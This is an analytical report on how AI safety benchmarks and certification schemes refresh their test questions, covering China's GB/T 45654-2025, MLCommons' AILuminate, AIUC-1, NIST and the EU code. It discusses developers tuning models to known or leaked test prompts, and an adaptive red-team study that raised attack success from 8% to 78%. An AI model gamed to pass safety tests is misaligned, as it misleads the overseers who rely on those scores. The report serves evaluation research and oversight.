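Some newer tests come with a plan for replacing their questions before they stop being informative, which could fix a weakness of the early datasets. But most of these plans let the test's owner decide how much to change, and outsiders can rarely see whether anything has changed. Replacing the questions also doesn't make a static test adaptive.

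### China's monthly question banks

China has the most precise timetable. GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), is a national standard for public chatbots and other public generative AI services. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports the registration of these services with the authorities.

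An appendix requires each provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The questions must cover 31 kinds of risk, from inciting people to overthrow the state to disclosing trade secrets. Providers also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, updated just as often. To pass, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000 or more questions from the main bank. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

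The standard doesn't specify how much of a question bank has to change. After a year, a provider that swapped one question a month would have replaced 12 of 2,000, or 0.6%, while one that replaced a random 5% every month would have replaced about 46%.

The procedure for assessing a model doesn't include a check on when the provider last updated the bank. The appendix is also labelled "for Reference", whereas the 90% pass mark is in the main text. The main text suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve their models and then retest them. The clauses on test banks don't require different questions for the final assessment, so a provider could in effect train its model on the questions used to assess it.

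The pass mark also doesn't prevent a model from failing badly on one subject. A bank of 2,000 questions might contain only 50 on promoting terrorism or extremism. A model that failed all 50 would lose about 2.5 percentage points and could still pass.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, thinks it is unclear how far China can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because developers compete fiercely and release models quickly. The standard doesn't require providers to publish their question banks, so the public can't see whether the questions change. Regulators could check by asking for last month's bank along with this month's and counting the new questions.

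### AILuminate's hidden prompts

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark on Singapore's core list, relies on secrecy as well as replacement. The official test uses 12,000 confidential prompts (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the test while watching for signs that developers have tuned their models to the old ones.

AILuminate's grades can become harder to earn even if the prompts stay the same. It compares a model's rate of unacceptable answers with that of a reference, the weaker of the two best-scoring small open models. A model with half the reference's rate or less gets "Very Good", and one with three times the rate or more gets "Poor". If the reference's rate fell from 2% this year to 0.6% next year, a model that stayed at 2% would drop from "Good" to "Poor". Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold,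 0.1%.

MLCommons also has rules for retiring results. A company that publishes a score from an old version must state that the score is "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". If the company doesn't comply, MLCommons can correct the record publicly, restrict the use of its trademarks or ban the system from the benchmark. Virus Bulletin had similar control over its VB100 award.

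It is too early to tell whether the prompts will change often enough. In April 2026, MLCommons (2026) warned that AILuminate "will still degrade over time". It described a system that would replace prompts when measurements showed a decline, for example because the prompts no longer distinguished between models. But it was still building the first parts of that system during 2026. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes a French version with its own 12,000 private prompts, but that doesn't refresh the English test.

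Rotation would also leave AILuminate a static test. Its prompts imitate naive users and users who know a few tricks, not expert attackers who adjust their approach. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised its prompts' success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. A model could therefore do well on new AILuminate prompts and still fail against a persistent attacker.

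### Whether secrecy makes a test last

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scored 26 benchmarks on how well their design protects them from becoming less informative over time. AILuminate scored 75 out of 100, ToxiGen scored 10, Anthropic's red-team data scored 5, and TruthfulQA and RealToxicityPrompts both scored 0.

The method multiplies the severity of each possible problem by its likelihood, then lowers the score for precautions that reduce either. For example, one problem is that developers could run a test as often as they like, which the team gave a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1. The team estimated that refusing to run tests on demand makes this 70% less likely, which lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.24.

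These scores measure precautions, not how long the benchmarks stayed useful. The estimates come from expert judgement, and several members of the team also worked on AILuminate. Benchmark owners don't have to prove that they follow the precautions they describe. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes an online practice test that uses the official private judge and about half of the full prompt set. If developers can run it repeatedly, they could learn a lot about the official test before taking it.

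Akhtar and colleagues found that hidden test sets did little to slow saturation, even once they took age, size and other properties into account. They advise benchmark creators not to rely on secrecy alone.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied were private, too few to rule out a large benefit from secrecy. If half of public benchmarks were saturated and secrecy cut that share to a quarter, there would still be a 26% chance that at least two of four private benchmarks were saturated, which would make secrecy look useless. The researchers also didn't record whether each benchmark's questions had been refreshed, so their study can't show whether refreshing works. They still recommend periodic refreshes and criteria for retiring a benchmark.

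Keeping test prompts secret may be worthwhile even if it doesn't slow saturation. Models can reach the top of a hidden test by becoming safer, but on a public test they may have seen the prompts. A near-perfect score on a hidden test is therefore better evidence of safety, as long as the prompts stay hidden.

Keeping prompts secret from a developer is difficult when testers have to send them to the developer's own service. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a possible solution from Google. In a pilot with MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and others, a Gemini Flash Lite model is tested on confidential benchmarks inside a sealed computing environment. The evaluators can't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and Google can't see the prompts. However, the environment is part of Google's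 cloud service, and sealing it doesn't help the public judge whether the hidden prompts are any good.

### Certificates and official guidance

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures them. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says the certification uses thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents and tests the agent's behaviour every quarter. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer who wants the latest quarterly result has to ask for it.

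A quarterly test can reuse the same scenarios. Doing so would show whether the agent had changed since the last quarter, but only new scenarios would stop vendors from tuning their agents to the test.

AIUC also controls most of the process. It writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Its founders argue that it has a reason to test properly because it would lose money if certified agents caused losses. The strength of that incentive depends on the expected claims, which could be small for a new kind of insurance. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC argued that conclusions from such reviews should be "subject to appropriate refresh", a phrase that does not specify how often.

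Government guidance has less force. In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, for comment. The guidance is voluntary, so NIST can't use it to retire a benchmark, whereas it could set an end date of September 2026 for FIPS 140-2 certificates. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, issued its own best practices in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers how to define objectives and select evaluations.

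Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise to evaluate their most powerful models with methods that are at least "state-of-the-art". This standard changes as methods improve, instead of on a timetable. In principle, it stops developers from relying on AdvBench's plain prompts, and nobody has to revise the code when a better method appears. But the European Commission's AI Office, whose enforcement powers over these developers began in August 2026, is mainly responsible for deciding what "state-of-the-art" means. Developers would learn how much the wording requires if the office rejected an evaluation as outdated.

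| Arrangement | What has to change | How often | Who checks | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654-2025 | An unspecified part of each question bank | At least monthly | No check on updates in the model assessment | In force since November 2025; banks not public |
| AILuminate | Prompts that no longer measure well | When measurements show a decline | MLCommons | Replacement system under construction in 2026 |
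| AIUC-1 | Test results, though not necessarily the scenarios | Quarterly, with an annual audit | AIUC and an auditor the vendor chooses | First auditor accredited |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Nothing compulsory | No binding interval | Whoever uses the guidance | Draft published January 2026 |
| EU code | Evaluation methods, as the field advances | No fixed interval | AI Office | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |

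### What replacement costs

New prompts take money and organisation. MLCommons hired three main suppliers for AILuminate's first version and paid two other companies for human labels on the answers used to train its judges. It now wants to add staff, volunteers from member organisations, approved members of the public and hired specialists. This should produce more varied prompts, but MLCommons' members include AI developers, so an employee of a tested company could write questions for the test. MLCommons plans to record who wrote each prompt and why the prompt was chosen. An auditor could use those records to look for conflicts of interest, but the public still couldn't inspect the prompts.

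MLCommons also needs developers' cooperation. Thousands of harmful requests would normally trigger a provider's abuse detection, so MLCommons makes agreements with providers to allow the requests. A provider that expected a poor grade might refuse.

Whoever chooses the new prompts can change a ranking even if the models stay the same. For example, replacing easy questions about fraud with hard ones about self-harm would lower the ranking of models that handle self-harm badly. To limit this, MLCommons plans to recheck the balance of subjects, difficulty and language whenever it adds or removes prompts.

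### Running old and new tests side by side

A new test normally breaks the comparison with earlier scores, but an overlap period can preserve much of it. Suppose Microsoft wanted to replace HarmBench in its safety ranking. For a year, it could run every model on both tests and publish the two scores together. It would then drop HarmBench from the ranking. One developer's models might have these attack success rates:

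| Model released in | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | Not tested |
| 2027 | 5% | 20% |
| 2028 | Not tested | 15% |

The 2027 model connects the two tests:

linked change = (5 / 8) × (15 / 20) = 0.47

By this estimate, the developer's failure rate fell by about 53% in two years, although neither test covers the whole period. Statisticians link price indexes in a similar way when they change the basket of goods.

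The calculation assumes that a proportional improvement means much the same on both tests, and results from the overlap year can be used to check this. If models improve by similar proportions and rank in nearly the same order on both tests, linking the scores is reasonable. If the results disagree as much as Golchin and Wetter's did when they reworded HarmBench's prompts, Microsoft should publish two separate series. Users would lose the long comparison, but the disagreement would show that it had been of little use.

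Microsoft would need to use the same judge throughout the overlap. MLCommons cites a 2026 study by Messing that attributes 44% to 61% of the variation in safety measurements to judges' disagreements over individual prompts. A new judge could easily create a difference that looked like a change in the models.

Testing models on both old and new prompts during an overlap can also reveal whether they were tuned to the old ones. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of 1,000 old prompts and 3% of 1,000 new ones. The gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. With only 100 prompts in each set, the same gap would be about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The new prompts might also be harder, but then other developers' models should show a similar gap. If only one developer's models show it, that developer has probably tuned them to the old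 prompts. Ghosh and colleagues list comparing new and old prompts as one of AILuminate's safeguards.

MLCommons could avoid a sudden break by replacing a few prompts at a time. It plans to use item response theory, the family of methods that includes the Rasch model that AIMS fitted to HarmBench. Testing models on both the remaining old prompts and the new ones shows how difficult the new ones are, which puts scores from different years on one scale. This works only if all the prompts measure roughly the same quality.

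### Which remedy each position favours

People who blame lock-in would introduce a new test with an overlap period, during which older models are scored on it too. Their explanation would gain support if, over the next few years, tests launched this way quickly replaced the old ones while equally good tests without older models' scores went unused.

If the main problem is that buyers and auditors only need something to file, they should require an expiry date for tests. The Cloud Security Alliance could ask vendors when they last changed their test questions and how many they replaced. If this explanation is right, vendors' reports should change within one audit cycle. China may provide an early warning of this remedy's limits. If providers there put a new date on their question banks every month but keep nearly all the questions, the update will be just another document to file.

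People who blame sellers' incentives for the continued use of outdated tests would let buyers choose the test. A hospital could use OWASP's vendor criteria to hire its own tester, commission hidden questions, or ask how much it costs to defeat the product's safeguards. Sellers' incentives would look important if advertised scores fell sharply on buyers' own questions and if vendors with weak products avoided hidden tests.

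Defenders of the old tests would keep them as a minimum standard and rerun them after every update, alongside newer tests. They would be right if SimpleSafetyTests still caught careless developers or faulty updates that the newer tests missed. But if every model that failed it also failed a newer test that cost no more to run, its longer record would be the only reason to keep it.
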